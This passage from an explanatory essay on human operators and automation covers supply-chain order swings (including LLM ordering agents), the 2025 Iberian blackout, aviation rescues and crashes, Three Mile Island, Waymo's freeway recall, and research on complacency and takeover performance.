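| 6 | 0 | 24 | 8 | 12 |
| 8 | 0 | 32 | 8 | 12 |
| 10 | 4 | 16 | 8 | 12 |
| 12 | 20 | 0 | 8 | 12 |

The first player makes the same mistake as the bather and orders the same missing kegs several times. Their stock rises to 32 kegs, runs out in week 12 and later climbs to 40. Their supplier sees weekly orders swing between 0 and 20 or more kegs, although customers buy exactly 8 a week.

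The second player has the situation under control by week 4, but their supplier still sees orders jump from 4 to 20 and then fall to 8. Even a careful player therefore amplifies a change once, so some of the swing comes from the delay itself rather than from anyone's error.

Lee and colleagues identified four operational causes of swings in supply-chain orders: forecasting demand, ordering in batches, rationing scarce goods and changing prices. Croson and Donohue removed all four from a supply-chain game, as *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (2026) recounts, but the swings remained, partly because players still failed to account fully for goods already on order. Croson and Donohue also let players see each other's stock, which reduced the swings but did not eliminate them, according to *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025).

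AI agents based on large language models now play the same game. According to *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*, they also fail to count the supply line fully, which contributes to the swings. Letting the agents negotiate with each other can reduce these swings. The agents also introduce a new source of instability, because their decisions can vary between runs even when demand and stock are identical. Long and colleagues found that orders varied widely when they reran the same game, so they added limits such as budget caps to prevent panic buying.

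An intelligent controller therefore does not guarantee a stable network. The second player's method requires only a little arithmetic, and a spreadsheet would apply it the same way every week.

### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the power grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed, and more than 50 million people lost electricity. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid companies, describes the blackout as the most severe in Europe in over 20 years and the first ever caused by excessive voltage. In the half hour before the blackout, operators took several steps to stop oscillations on the grid, and those steps raised the voltage.

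Bialek (2026), in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout*, explains how the power that transmission lines carry affects the voltage. Some of the energy on an alternating-current grid flows back and forth without doing useful work, and engineers call this flow reactive power. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage, and equipment that produces it raises the voltage. A transmission line produces a fairly constant amount and absorbs an amount proportional to the square of the current, so halving the current cuts the absorption to a quarter. The voltage therefore rises when lines carry little power. Operators can lower it by connecting reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power, or by switching off some lines so that the others carry more.

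The oscillations came in two episodes. The first, from 12:03 to 12:08, had a swing about every 1.6 seconds and was mainly within Spain and Portugal. Bialek attributes it to the automatic controls of a solar or wind plant. The second, from 12:19 to 12:22, had a swing about every five seconds and followed a familiar pattern in which generators in Iberia swing against those in eastern Europe.

Such swings can grow, so the operators followed a procedure that the Spanish grid company, Red Eléctrica, had agreed with its French counterpart.

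| Step | Purpose | Effect on voltage |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnect ten transmission lines | strengthen the grid | raised it, because each line carried less current |
| Reduce exports to France | reduce the flow between the swinging regions | raised it, because lines across Spain carried less current |
| Disconnect some reactors | restore voltage that had dipped during the swings | raised it, because these reactors no longer absorbed reactive power |
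| Hold the direct-current link to France at constant power | damp the swings | no direct effect |

Red Eléctrica (2025) defended the last step, saying it had worked well for years. The panel found that the steps damped the oscillations and naturally raised the voltage, which was still within the permitted range.

By 12:32, the oscillations had died down and the main grid was below 420 kilovolts. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* describes what happened next. Large solar and wind plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts in less than a minute. Spanish rules required them to absorb reactive power in proportion to their output, so they absorbed less of it and the voltage rose. At 12:32:57, a protective device disconnected a transformer near Granada, which cut off another 355 megawatts. Plants producing 727 megawatts disconnected at 12:33:16, and plants producing 928 megawatts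 disconnected over the next two seconds.

Every plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power and left the lines more lightly loaded. This raised the voltage further and made more plants disconnect. Each plant was sensibly protecting its equipment from high voltage, as a driver sensibly brakes, but its protection increased the danger to the others. At 12:33:24, 27 seconds after the transformer near Granada disconnected, Iberia's last link to the rest of Europe failed.

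### Manual and automatic control in the blackout

Manual control was too slow for the rise in voltage. In Spain, operators switch reactors by hand. They had disconnected some during the oscillations and connected others as the voltage rose, which helped to stabilise it until 12:32. About 58% of the country's reactor capacity was then in service, and the panel concluded that the operators could not connect the rest in time. In France, Bialek notes, about half of the reactors can connect automatically when the voltage rises quickly.

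But several automatic systems performed badly too:

- Solar and wind plants absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage was.
- Conventional power stations are supposed to regulate voltage automatically, but several large ones delivered the required reactive power less than 75% of the time.
- Protective devices at some plants acted at voltages that the plants should have withstood.
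- Automatic load shedding cuts off customers when the grid's frequency falls. It worked as designed, but its designers had a shortage of generation in mind. Cutting off customers lightened the load on the lines and so made the overvoltage worse, though Bialek reports that the collapse would have happened anyway.

In Portugal, unlike in Spain, larger solar and wind plants help to control voltage. No Portuguese plants disconnected until 12:33:18, when the collapse in Spain was already under way. The two grids differ in other ways, including a lower voltage limit in Portugal, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but it suggests that Spain could have avoided much of the trouble by requiring its existing plants to help control voltage. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) points out that Red Eléctrica had identified this gap in the rules and was waiting for the regulator to approve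 new requirements.

### How much responsibility did the operators have?

The panel found no single root cause, but two of the contributing factors it identified involve the operators' work. The lines were more lightly loaded after the damping steps, and operators switched reactors manually. The operators took the damping steps under an agreed procedure, and other people had decided long before that reactors would have no automatic switches. The panel did not set out to answer this section's question, and its report states that it does not allocate liability or responsibility to anyone.

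Red Eléctrica said it "did not fail" and that the report showed no breach on its part that could have caused the blackout, according to Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026). This reads too much into the report, because the panel does not assign responsibility and so cannot clear anyone of it. In April 2026, Spain's competition and markets regulator opened investigations into Red Eléctrica and the large power companies. It had published no results when Bialek wrote in August.

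The strongest criticism of the control room comes from *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) by EPRI, an American research institute. Its engineers counted more than a hundred manual switching actions affecting voltage that morning. In one ten-minute period, operators disconnected 17 reactors, reconnected 5 lines and twice changed the voltage settings of direct-current links. They switched one reactor in the south six times in three hours.

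Control rooms typically have software that checks whether the grid could survive a further fault, but it runs only every five to fifteen minutes. Operators who switch equipment more often than that act before they know the full effect of their last action. EPRI did not know which tools the Spanish control room had or what they showed that day.

Iberdrola and Endesa, which paid for this review, own power plants in Spain and so have an interest in drawing attention to the grid company. EPRI also wrote it before the panel published its final report. The count of switching actions is probably sound, though, because EPRI drew on the panel's earlier list.

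EPRI's claim that the damping steps were relatively ineffective is harder to judge. It is based partly on measurements taken during the oscillations and partly on the fact that new oscillations kept appearing. The panel, however, considered the steps successful. Both may be partly right. Bialek warns that the usual remedies for swings between regions may not work on an oscillation driven by a plant's own controls, as in the first episode. In that case, some of the steps may have raised the voltage without doing much to stop the oscillation.

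The effect of one step, the cut in exports, did not last. ESIG (2026), a group of grid engineers, notes that power exchanges between Spain and France increased again after the first episode. By 12:15 this increase had cancelled the effect of the cut, and four minutes later the second oscillation began.

The panel recommends that grid companies switch reactors automatically and that generators respond directly to voltage wherever possible. Spain began authorising renewable plants to do so in October 2025. Automatic reactors will need careful settings, because a device that reacts to every dip during an oscillation could switch in and out with the swings. Transformers that adjust voltage automatically already have this problem, so engineers build in delays to keep them from switching back and forth. On 28 April those delays made the transformers too slow to help.

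## When do operators save a system from a situation nobody planned for?

Operators can save a system from an unplanned situation if they understand roughly what has gone wrong, have time to try something, and can undo it if it fails. Automation often can't help in such situations because it acts on its designers' assumptions. In the Iberian blackout, for example, automatic load shedding acted on such assumptions and worsened the overvoltage.

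### Steering with the engines

The best-known rescue of this kind is United Airlines Flight 232, which left Denver on 19 July 1989 with 296 people on board. According to the *Aircraft Accident Report* (1990) by the NTSB, the American agency that investigates transport accidents, the three-engined DC-10 was cruising at 37,000 feet when a disk in its tail engine broke apart. The debris disabled all three hydraulic systems, so the pilots could no longer move the control surfaces. The manufacturer, the airline and the regulator had considered the loss of all three systems so unlikely that there was no procedure for it.

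The aircraft began a descending turn to the right and did not respond to the controls. The captain reduced thrust on the left engine, and the wings levelled. The crew inferred from this that they could steer with the two remaining engines. The autopilot could not have levelled the wings, because it steered with the same control surfaces that had stopped responding.

The nose also kept rising and falling about once a minute. The crew added power when it dropped and reduced power when it rose. They could do this by hand because the swing was slow. A two-second delay is 12 degrees of a one-minute cycle but a full cycle of the Enterprise's oscillation. An off-duty pilot who trained and tested other DC-10 pilots came forward from first class and worked the throttles, one in each hand, while the captain and first officer tried the other controls.

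The pilots reached the runway at Sioux City, Iowa, 44 minutes after the engine failed. About 100 feet above the ground, the nose and the right wing dropped. The aircraft was descending at 1,620 feet per minute, so it hit the ground less than four seconds later, too soon for a change in thrust to help. The crash killed 111 people, and another died a month later.

The NTSB then had other DC-10 pilots try the landing in a simulator. They could control the speed, the direction or the touchdown point separately, but controlling them all at once was virtually impossible. The board concluded that no training would have made a safe landing possible and that the crew had "greatly exceeded reasonable expectations".

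They were also lucky. Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj (2023) point out in *The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation*, a report for the American aviation regulator, that the day was clear, the land was flat and the local emergency services were changing shifts, which doubled the available staff. The pilot from first class, one of four in the cockpit, had also heard about a Japanese airliner that crashed in 1985 after losing its hydraulics, and had used a simulator to practise flying with only the throttles.

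In 1991, both engines of a Scandinavian Airlines flight failed shortly after take-off. A captain who was travelling as a passenger helped to land the aircraft in a field, and everyone survived. The airline's checklist gave no flap settings for a landing without engines, but this captain had written a private checklist for another type of aircraft that did.

Engineers can also automate techniques that operators discover in such cases. After people found that an airliner could be steered with its engines, NASA wrote software that does this by adjusting thrust, and the software proved better at it than people were. In 1995, a test pilot used it to land an MD-11, the DC-10's successor, safely.

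### Sorting through the fault messages

On 4 November 2010, an engine of a Qantas Airbus A380 burst about four minutes after the aircraft left Singapore with 469 people on board. Fragments cut wires and pipes in the wing. The crew of Qantas Flight 32 had almost the opposite problem to the United crew's. They could still steer, but they faced dozens of fault messages, most with a procedure to follow. Australia's accident investigators reported that the crew took about 50 minutes to work through the initial procedures.

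The warning software matched a procedure to each fault separately. It could not detect that the faults had a common cause, or that this cause might make some procedures dangerous. For example, the fuel in the wings was out of balance. Pilots normally correct this by moving fuel between tanks, but the crew decided against it because the pipes might be damaged.

An earlier flight shows why this mattered. In 2001, the crew of Air Transat Flight 236 received a fuel imbalance warning over the Atlantic and moved fuel from the left wing to the right. As Sarter and colleagues recount, the right side had a leak, so the transferred fuel was lost. Both engines eventually stopped, and the pilots glided to the Azores, where they landed without any deaths.

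The Qantas crew also had to find out whether they could stop on the runway. The landing software at first gave no result. The crew removed the wet-runway settings, since the runway was dry, and the software then calculated that they would stop with 100 metres to spare. Before the approach they tested how the aircraft handled, which gave them evidence that didn't depend on damaged sensors. They landed safely, with about 150 metres of runway left.

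Several things helped the crew. A training check had put five pilots in the cockpit, two more than planned for the flight. The aircraft could circle near the airport while they worked, and the autopilot did much of the flying, which helped give them time to use their judgement.

In *Flightcrew Response to Aircraft System Failures*, Chandra, Sparko and Kendra (2023) compared five accidents, including Qantas 32. They observed that experienced crews made well-reasoned and well-timed decisions, and that time pressure affected how crews responded. They call these observations somewhat speculative, and the regulator had chosen the five accidents. They also found, from pilots' own incident reports, that pilots have difficulty deciding when to stop diagnosing a fault and start planning to land elsewhere.

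### How often do pilots save flights?

Famous rescues do not show how often operators help. Holbrook (2019), in *Exploring Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, a NASA presentation, offers a rough calculation:

1. Airlines worldwide made about 244 million jet flights from 2007 to 2016, and 388 ended in accidents.
2. Human error plays a part in up to 80% of accidents, which would be about 310 of them.
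3. Pilots deal with aircraft malfunctions on about 20% of normal flights, which would be about 48.8 million flights.

Dividing the last figure by the second gives about 157,000 flights with a managed malfunction for every accident involving human error. BALPA, the British pilots' union, presents this ratio as a NASA estimate that other pilots intervene about 157,000 times "to keep flights safe" for every pilot error that contributes to an accident.

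Holbrook calls the calculation a "thought experiment", and it can't support the union's wording. The 80% covers human error in general, not only pilots' errors. United 232 would count as an accident involving human error, because the NTSB traced it to maintenance inspectors who missed a crack. Many of the 48.8 million malfunctions were probably minor, so those flights would have been safe whatever the pilots did.

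The calculation does provide a threshold. If more than one in 157,000 of these malfunctions would have become an accident without a crew, then pilots prevented more accidents than human error contributed to. That condition very likely holds for today's airliners, which are designed for a crew. But the alternative to a crewed airliner is one designed to fly without pilots, and nobody has comparable figures for how it would handle malfunctions.

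The stronger part of NASA's argument is that airlines study the few flights that go wrong and collect little data about why the rest go well. *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues, 2019) compares this gap to a problem from the Second World War. Engineers wanted to add armour where returning bombers had bullet holes, until the statistician Abraham Wald pointed out that bombers hit elsewhere had not returned.

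To fill this gap, the team interviewed 21 airline pilots about unexpected events on routine flights. They also examined data from 1,000 flights, half of which had been too fast at 1,000 feet. They used an algorithm to look for early signs of excessive speed, then examined flights that showed these signs but were not too fast in the end. On one, the pilot had selected a new speed in time, and on another, the pilot had slowed the descent. This is better evidence than the ratio because it compares flights that started to go wrong in similar ways, but it consists of a few examples and gives no rate.

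Studying only successes would make operators look more reliable than they are. Sarter and colleagues deliberately chose accidents in which pilots "saved the day", so their cases show what crews can do but not how often they do it. They partly correct for this by comparing several flights that lost power in both engines but ended very differently. One was TransAsia Flight 235, which crashed in Taipei in 2015 after one engine failed and the captain shut down the other by mistake.

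### Three Mile Island

The worst accident at an American nuclear power station happened because operators overrode a safety system that was working. On 28 March 1979, pumps stopped supplying water to the steam generators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened to reduce it. The reactor shut down automatically, but the valve stuck open and cooling water began to escape.

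A light in the control room went out, which showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close the valve, but the operators concluded that the valve had closed. Emergency pumps started automatically and forced water into the reactor. No instrument directly measured how much water covered the core, so the operators relied on the level in a connected tank, the pressurizer. This level was rising because steam was forming in the reactor and water was flowing through the tank towards the open valve.

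The operators had been trained never to let that tank fill completely, so less than five minutes into the accident they shut off one emergency pump and sharply reduced the flow from the other. The valve stayed open for more than two hours, until a supervisor who had just arrived asked for a backup valve to be closed. About half of the core melted, although little radiation escaped.

The Kemeny Commission, which President Carter appointed to investigate the Three Mile Island accident, concluded that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. It also found fault with their training, the control room and the companies involved. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977, the same kind of valve had stuck open and operators had also cut back the emergency cooling. They found the open valve after about 20 minutes. Their reactor was running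 at only 9% of full power, and it suffered no damage.

The operators at both plants made the same mistake, with very different results. This supports Holbrook and colleagues' warning against judging behaviour by its outcome, since the outcome doesn't always reflect the quality of the decision.

### What improvisation requires

Improvising is largely trial and error, so a simple model can show what it depends on. Suppose each attempt to fix a problem has a chance p of working, and each failed attempt has a chance h of ruining the system for good. An attempt that fails but allows another then has a probability of r = (1 − p)(1 − h). If there is time for n attempts:

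chance of success = p + pr + pr² + … + prⁿ⁻¹ = p × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

The figures in the table are illustrative.

| Conditions | Chance that an attempt works | Attempts | Chance that a failure is final | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good understanding, ample time, reversible actions | 30% | 10 | 0% | 97% |
| Little time | 30% | 2 | 0% | 51% |
| Some actions irreversible | 30% | 10 | 20% | 68% |
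| Poor understanding | 5% | 10 | 0% | 40% |

United's crew could try a throttle setting, watch the horizon and reverse the change if the aircraft responded badly. They did this for most of 44 minutes and gradually learned what worked. Just above the runway, they had no time for another attempt. Air Transat's crew had time, but they could not recover the fuel they had moved into the leaking side.

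The model overestimates the chance that operators who misunderstand the situation will recover, because it treats their attempts as independent. The operators at Three Mile Island had two hours in which they could have turned the pumps back on. But they interpreted new readings in light of their belief that the valve was closed, so the extra time did not help them much. More time helps only if something or someone can correct the operators' understanding, such as an unambiguous instrument or a colleague who does not already share their belief.

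Three Mile Island and Air Transat 236 have something else in common. Neither crew recognised that their situation was new. They saw a tank that was too full or a fuel imbalance, and they responded as they would have on an ordinary day. Operators who know that they are facing something unfamiliar, as United's crew did from the first minute, at least have a reason to test their assumptions. (People who have only been watching a machine are often slower to notice that anything is wrong.)

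### How driverless cars meet the unexpected

Driverless cars can misread a situation in the same way. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo robotaxis drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101 near San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were running a "traffic break" on Interstate 280. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing*, explains that in a traffic break, officers weave slowly across all lanes with their lights on to hold back the cars behind them. Hogan had never heard of traffic breaks before moving to California, but slowed down and stayed behind the police the first time one happened.

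California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo replied that the construction incident had involved no collisions or injuries. It then suspended freeway rides across the country and, on 20 November, recalled its software because of problems with closed freeway lanes and with intersections where a person directs traffic by hand.

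Waymo had already tried to fix part of this. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company paused freeway rides in May 2026 and reported more than a dozen cases of its cars entering closed work zones. It resumed the rides later that year, and the problem returned. A software update has the advantage of reaching every car at once, whereas only one of the pilots on United 232 had learned the lesson of the 1985 crash in Japan. But an update helps only if it also covers the next variation of the problem.

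Waymo's cars can request advice from a person elsewhere, but classifying a closed lane as open would not trigger a request. The cars also share the same software, so they can all make the same mistake, whereas when one human driver misreads a row of cones, the drivers behind usually read it correctly.

### Better on average, worse in rare situations

Waymo's overall safety record is nevertheless very good. In 2025, Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues published a peer-reviewed study in *Traffic Injury Prevention* covering 56.7 million miles that the company's cars had driven with nobody behind the wheel, up to January 2025. The cars had about 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers in the same cities, though the margin of error was wide because such crashes are rare. They did not do significantly worse in any of the 11 crash types examined. Waymo's more recent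 figures, which Potter quotes, are 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with injuries.

The study and the freeway ban are compatible. The study's data ended ten months before Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public, so it provides little evidence about freeways. It also grouped crashes by who or what collided, not by whether the road was in an unusual state.

Even an average that included every road could hide a serious weakness. Suppose human drivers have 4 injury crashes per million miles in all conditions, and a driverless car has 0.8. If one mile in 10,000 is unusual, and on those miles the car crashes 100 times as often as a person would, its overall rate rises only to 0.84, which is still 79% below the human rate.

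This calculation also supports the case for the automated car. With these numbers, replacing human drivers would prevent more than three injury crashes per million miles, even though the car performs very badly on unusual roads. Taking it off all roads would cause far more injuries than it prevented. However, an average for passengers and other drivers offers little reassurance to construction workers, who spend their working days on those unusual roads and rely on closed lanes staying empty.

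California's response fits this evidence fairly well. Waymo can still carry passengers on ordinary streets, where its record is strongest, and can test on freeways with a trained specialist at the wheel. To resume driverless freeway service, it must show that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The "other hazards" are the hardest to test because nobody can list them all.

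## Why do people who mostly watch a machine take over badly?

People who mostly watch a machine tend to take over badly because they lack recent practice, know little about the current situation and may not be paying attention. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. The crews of United 232 and Qantas 32 largely escaped it because their engines failed unmistakably and they had most of an hour to respond. Other operators have had only seconds, and some did not know anything was wrong.

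### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983) gave the classic account in *Ironies of Automation*, which is mainly about chemical works and similar plants. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate what they can and leave operators the rest, including the hardest tasks, such as dealing with unfamiliar faults. Automation also removes the routine work through which operators used to learn how the plant behaves.

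Bainbridge predicted that operators who mostly watch could make a plant unstable when they take over. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with few actions, and it settles quickly, whereas an inexperienced operator makes it swing around the target. Manual skills fade without use, especially the fine judgement of gain and timing, so an expert who has only watched for a long time may perform like a beginner.

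Small losses of both can be enough to make the aircraft oscillate. In the earlier example, a pilot with a crossover frequency of 3 radians per second and a delay of 0.3 seconds had a phase margin of 38 degrees. If the pilot were out of practice and corrected 20% more strongly, the margin would fall to 28 degrees. Reacting 0.15 seconds later would instead reduce it to 13 degrees. Doing both would reduce it to about minus 3 degrees, and the aircraft would start to oscillate.

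The swings also make the original fault harder to find, because the operator can't easily tell whether the equipment is faulty or their own last correction was wrong. People usually have to take over when something has already failed, so they need more skill than usual at that moment.

Operators also need to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who takes over from a computer in an emergency doesn't have time to do this.

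Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't watch a display for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. Making operators keep a log while they watch for faults doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Checking a computer's decisions is even harder. If a plant uses a computer because it decides faster and considers more factors than a person can, nobody can check each decision in time.

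The American army faced this difficulty with its Patriot air defence missiles. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) reports that Patriot successfully engaged ballistic missiles in both Gulf wars while operators only monitored it. But it also misidentified targets, which led to an unacceptable number of attacks on friendly forces. Returning to manual control was unrealistic because the incoming missiles were too fast.

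Bainbridge's paper is mostly argument, with few measurements. Later researchers have tested parts of it separately.

### Lapses of attention

The best-known experiment on attention is in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). Forty people used a simple flight simulator in four half-hour sessions. They kept a target centred with a joystick and managed the fuel in several tanks, while a computer monitored the gauges and corrected faults. They also had to catch any faults the computer missed.

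*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes a version with 24 people, in which 16 faults occurred in every ten-minute period. For some participants, the computer corrected the same number each period, either 14 or 9. For others, it alternated between 14 and 9 from one period to the next.

The two groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes. After that, the people whose computer alternated in reliability caught many more of the faults it missed. Their detection rate passed 80% after 40 minutes, while the rate for people with the consistent computer stayed low. Average reliability was the same in both groups, so consistent reliability seems to have made people stop checking.

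More surprisingly, people did no better with the computer that consistently missed 7 faults out of 16 than with the one that missed 2. When the computer stopped correcting faults altogether for the last 20 minutes, the people who had worked with a consistent computer improved but didn't catch up with the others.

Parasuraman and colleagues called this complacency, but another of their results points to divided attention rather than laziness. When watching the gauges was the only task, people were very efficient at catching the faults the computer missed, whether or not the computer was consistent. In the version with several tasks, the experimenters had told participants to focus on the joystick and the fuel, but also to supervise the computer. With three tasks to do at once, it is sensible to look away from a gauge that the computer usually handles.

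People with nothing else to do may still watch unreliably when faults are rare. Faults were frequent in the simulator, whereas Bainbridge's half-hour limit concerns displays on which almost nothing happens. Experience may not help much. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports complacency in experts as well as novices and concludes that simple practice does not overcome it.

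### Losing track of the situation

An operator can look at the right display and still not understand what is happening. In an experiment published in 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris had people make navigation decisions for a car with the help of an expert system, a program that reasons from stored rules. They varied how much the people decided for themselves, from everything to nothing. Then the system failed, and the people had to decide without it.

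People who were less aware of the situation took longer to decide after the failure. Those who had only watched could still report basic facts about the situation, but they understood less about what those facts meant for their task. An alarm can quickly draw someone's attention to a display, but it can't provide this understanding.

People also seem to stay involved when they carry out actions themselves. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, 30 people did a simulated control task with different degrees of automation. While the machine worked, they benefited most from having it carry out the actions. When it failed, people who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered less well.

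### Losing the skill

Skill is harder to study because it fades slowly. Short periods of automation may not harm it. In another experiment by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, people did a task by hand, gave it to a computer for ten minutes and then took it back. They did not perform significantly worse, although only six people tried this with each task.

More worrying evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) measured how often 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in the three months before and the three months after the centres began using AI to highlight possible growths on the screen.

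| Examinations | Number | Share with an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before it arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after it arrived | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI | 734 | 25.3% |

When the doctors worked without AI, their detection rate was six percentage points lower than before. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop. But the study was observational, with no randomly chosen group of doctors who kept working without AI, so anything else that changed in those months could have caused it.

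The table suggests something else did change. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more rushed or tired. Detection with AI was also lower than the earlier rate without it, although randomised trials usually find that this kind of AI raises detection. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas.

Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may have kept the skill but become less attentive after relying on the AI to show them where to look. A trial could separate these explanations by randomly assigning doctors to work with or without AI for a year and then testing all of them without it.

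### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The captain had left the cockpit to rest a few minutes earlier, so two co-pilots were flying the aircraft at 35,000 feet. The BEA, France's accident investigation agency, reconstructed what happened next from the flight recorders in its 2012 report.

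| Seconds after the autopilot disconnected | Events |
|---|---|
| 0 | The aircraft begins to roll right. One co-pilot takes the controls, moves the stick left and also pulls it back. |
| 11 | The other co-pilot says that they have lost the speeds. |
| First 30 | The flying pilot moves the stick almost from stop to stop, and the aircraft rolls from side to side. The nose rises above 10 degrees and the aircraft climbs at up to 7,000 feet per minute. |
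| About 30 | The left-hand display shows a correct airspeed again. The flying pilot has lowered the nose somewhat after a warning from the other pilot, but the aircraft is still climbing. |
| 46 | The stall warning starts to sound continuously. The pilot adds thrust and keeps pulling back. The aircraft reaches about 38,000 feet, then falls. |
| 97 | The captain returns. |
| 100 | The stall warning stops, although the aircraft is still stalled and falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. |
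| 263 | The aircraft hits the sea. |

In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. But this aircraft was flying normally when the autopilot disconnected. If the co-pilot had kept the nose and thrust roughly where they were, the aircraft would probably have kept flying until the speed readings returned.

The co-pilot took the controls within about a second, so inattention doesn't explain the crash. Gaps in skill and understanding explain more of it. Neither co-pilot had been trained to fly by hand at high altitude or to deal with unreliable airspeed there. The flight computers had also switched to a backup mode, in which the aircraft responded differently to sideways stick movements and no longer had stall protection. The early rolling resembles Bainbridge's prediction that an unpractised operator will correct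 too strongly.

The aircraft then gave the pilots misleading feedback. Its software treated readings at very low speeds as invalid and silenced the stall warning. When the pilot lowered the nose about half a minute later, the readings became valid and the warning started again, so the right correction seemed to cause the problem.

Automation can't be the whole explanation, however. The BEA examined other flights that had lost their speed readings in cruise, and those crews had kept control. It also criticised the coordination between the two co-pilots, who never agreed on what was happening. A single accident also can't establish how often sudden takeovers go this badly.

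### The crash in Tempe

An Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 while she was pushing a bicycle across a road at night. The car was driving itself, and an operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and intervene. The NTSB's report gives the sequence:

1. The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour.
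2. The software kept changing its classification of her, between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time it discarded her earlier movements, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path.
3. With 1.2 seconds left, the software determined that it could no longer steer around her. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before responding to such an emergency, so that false alarms would not cause violent braking.
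4. An alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact. The operator took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before it and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

As with the Gripen's warning light, a delay that engineers had added to reduce false alarms made the alarm useless.

The operator had spent about a third of the time the car was moving looking down towards a phone that was streaming a television programme, and looked up about a second before impact. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs about 57 metres to stop from 44 miles per hour, so the operator would have had to notice Herzberg about three seconds before impact to stop in time. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

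The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but it also criticised Uber for doing too little about complacency. Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one a few months before the crash, so it relied on one person to stay alert for hours in a car that usually drove itself well. Other operators in the same job would also have had lapses, though this doesn't excuse watching television.

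### How long does it take to resume driving?

In 2019, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues combined 129 studies of people taking over from automated driving. The average takeover time was about 2.7 seconds, but averages in individual experiments ranged from under a second to almost 20 seconds. People were slower when holding a phone or looking at another task. They were faster when the situation was urgent, when a sound or vibration alerted them, and when they had already taken over once during the experiment.

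These figures mostly measure how soon drivers touch the controls or first use them. In a 2014 simulator study, Merat and colleagues found that drivers took much longer, 35 to 40 seconds, to steer steadily again. At 70 miles per hour, a car travels about 85 metres in 2.7 seconds and more than a kilometre in 40 seconds. Ten seconds' warning therefore gives the average driver time to take the wheel, but not to regain their usual control.

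The delay in the crossover model applies to every correction, but the wait before a takeover happens only once, so it can't make the car oscillate by itself. The error may grow during the wait, though, and the driver then has to make a large correction before regaining a feel for the car.

How much drivers lose track of the situation depends partly on what they do while the car drives. The 2014 review *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* found that drivers who did other tasks were less aware of the situation with automation than in manual driving. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes the research on cars that still need supervision as mixed. Some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more often when the automation was on, but others did not.

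### Does more automation make failures worse?

If automation weakens attention, awareness and skill, then the more work a machine has been doing, the worse people should cope when it fails. This prediction is called the lumberjack effect, from the idea that taller trees fall harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend it in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for degree of automation). Their evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 studies, led by Onnasch. It used rank correlations, where +1 means that a measure always rose with the degree of automation and −1 means that it always fell.

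| Measure | Studies | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation generally improved performance in routine work and worsened it after a failure, though the harm was less consistent. Of the nine studies that measured performance after a failure, five found that more automation made it worse, three found practically no effect and one found an improvement.

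The pattern was stronger in six studies comparing machines that only gather or analyse information with machines that also recommend or choose actions. The correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90, but only two of the six studies measured such performance, and both came from the same research group in Berlin. This limits the finding's use as a guide for designers.

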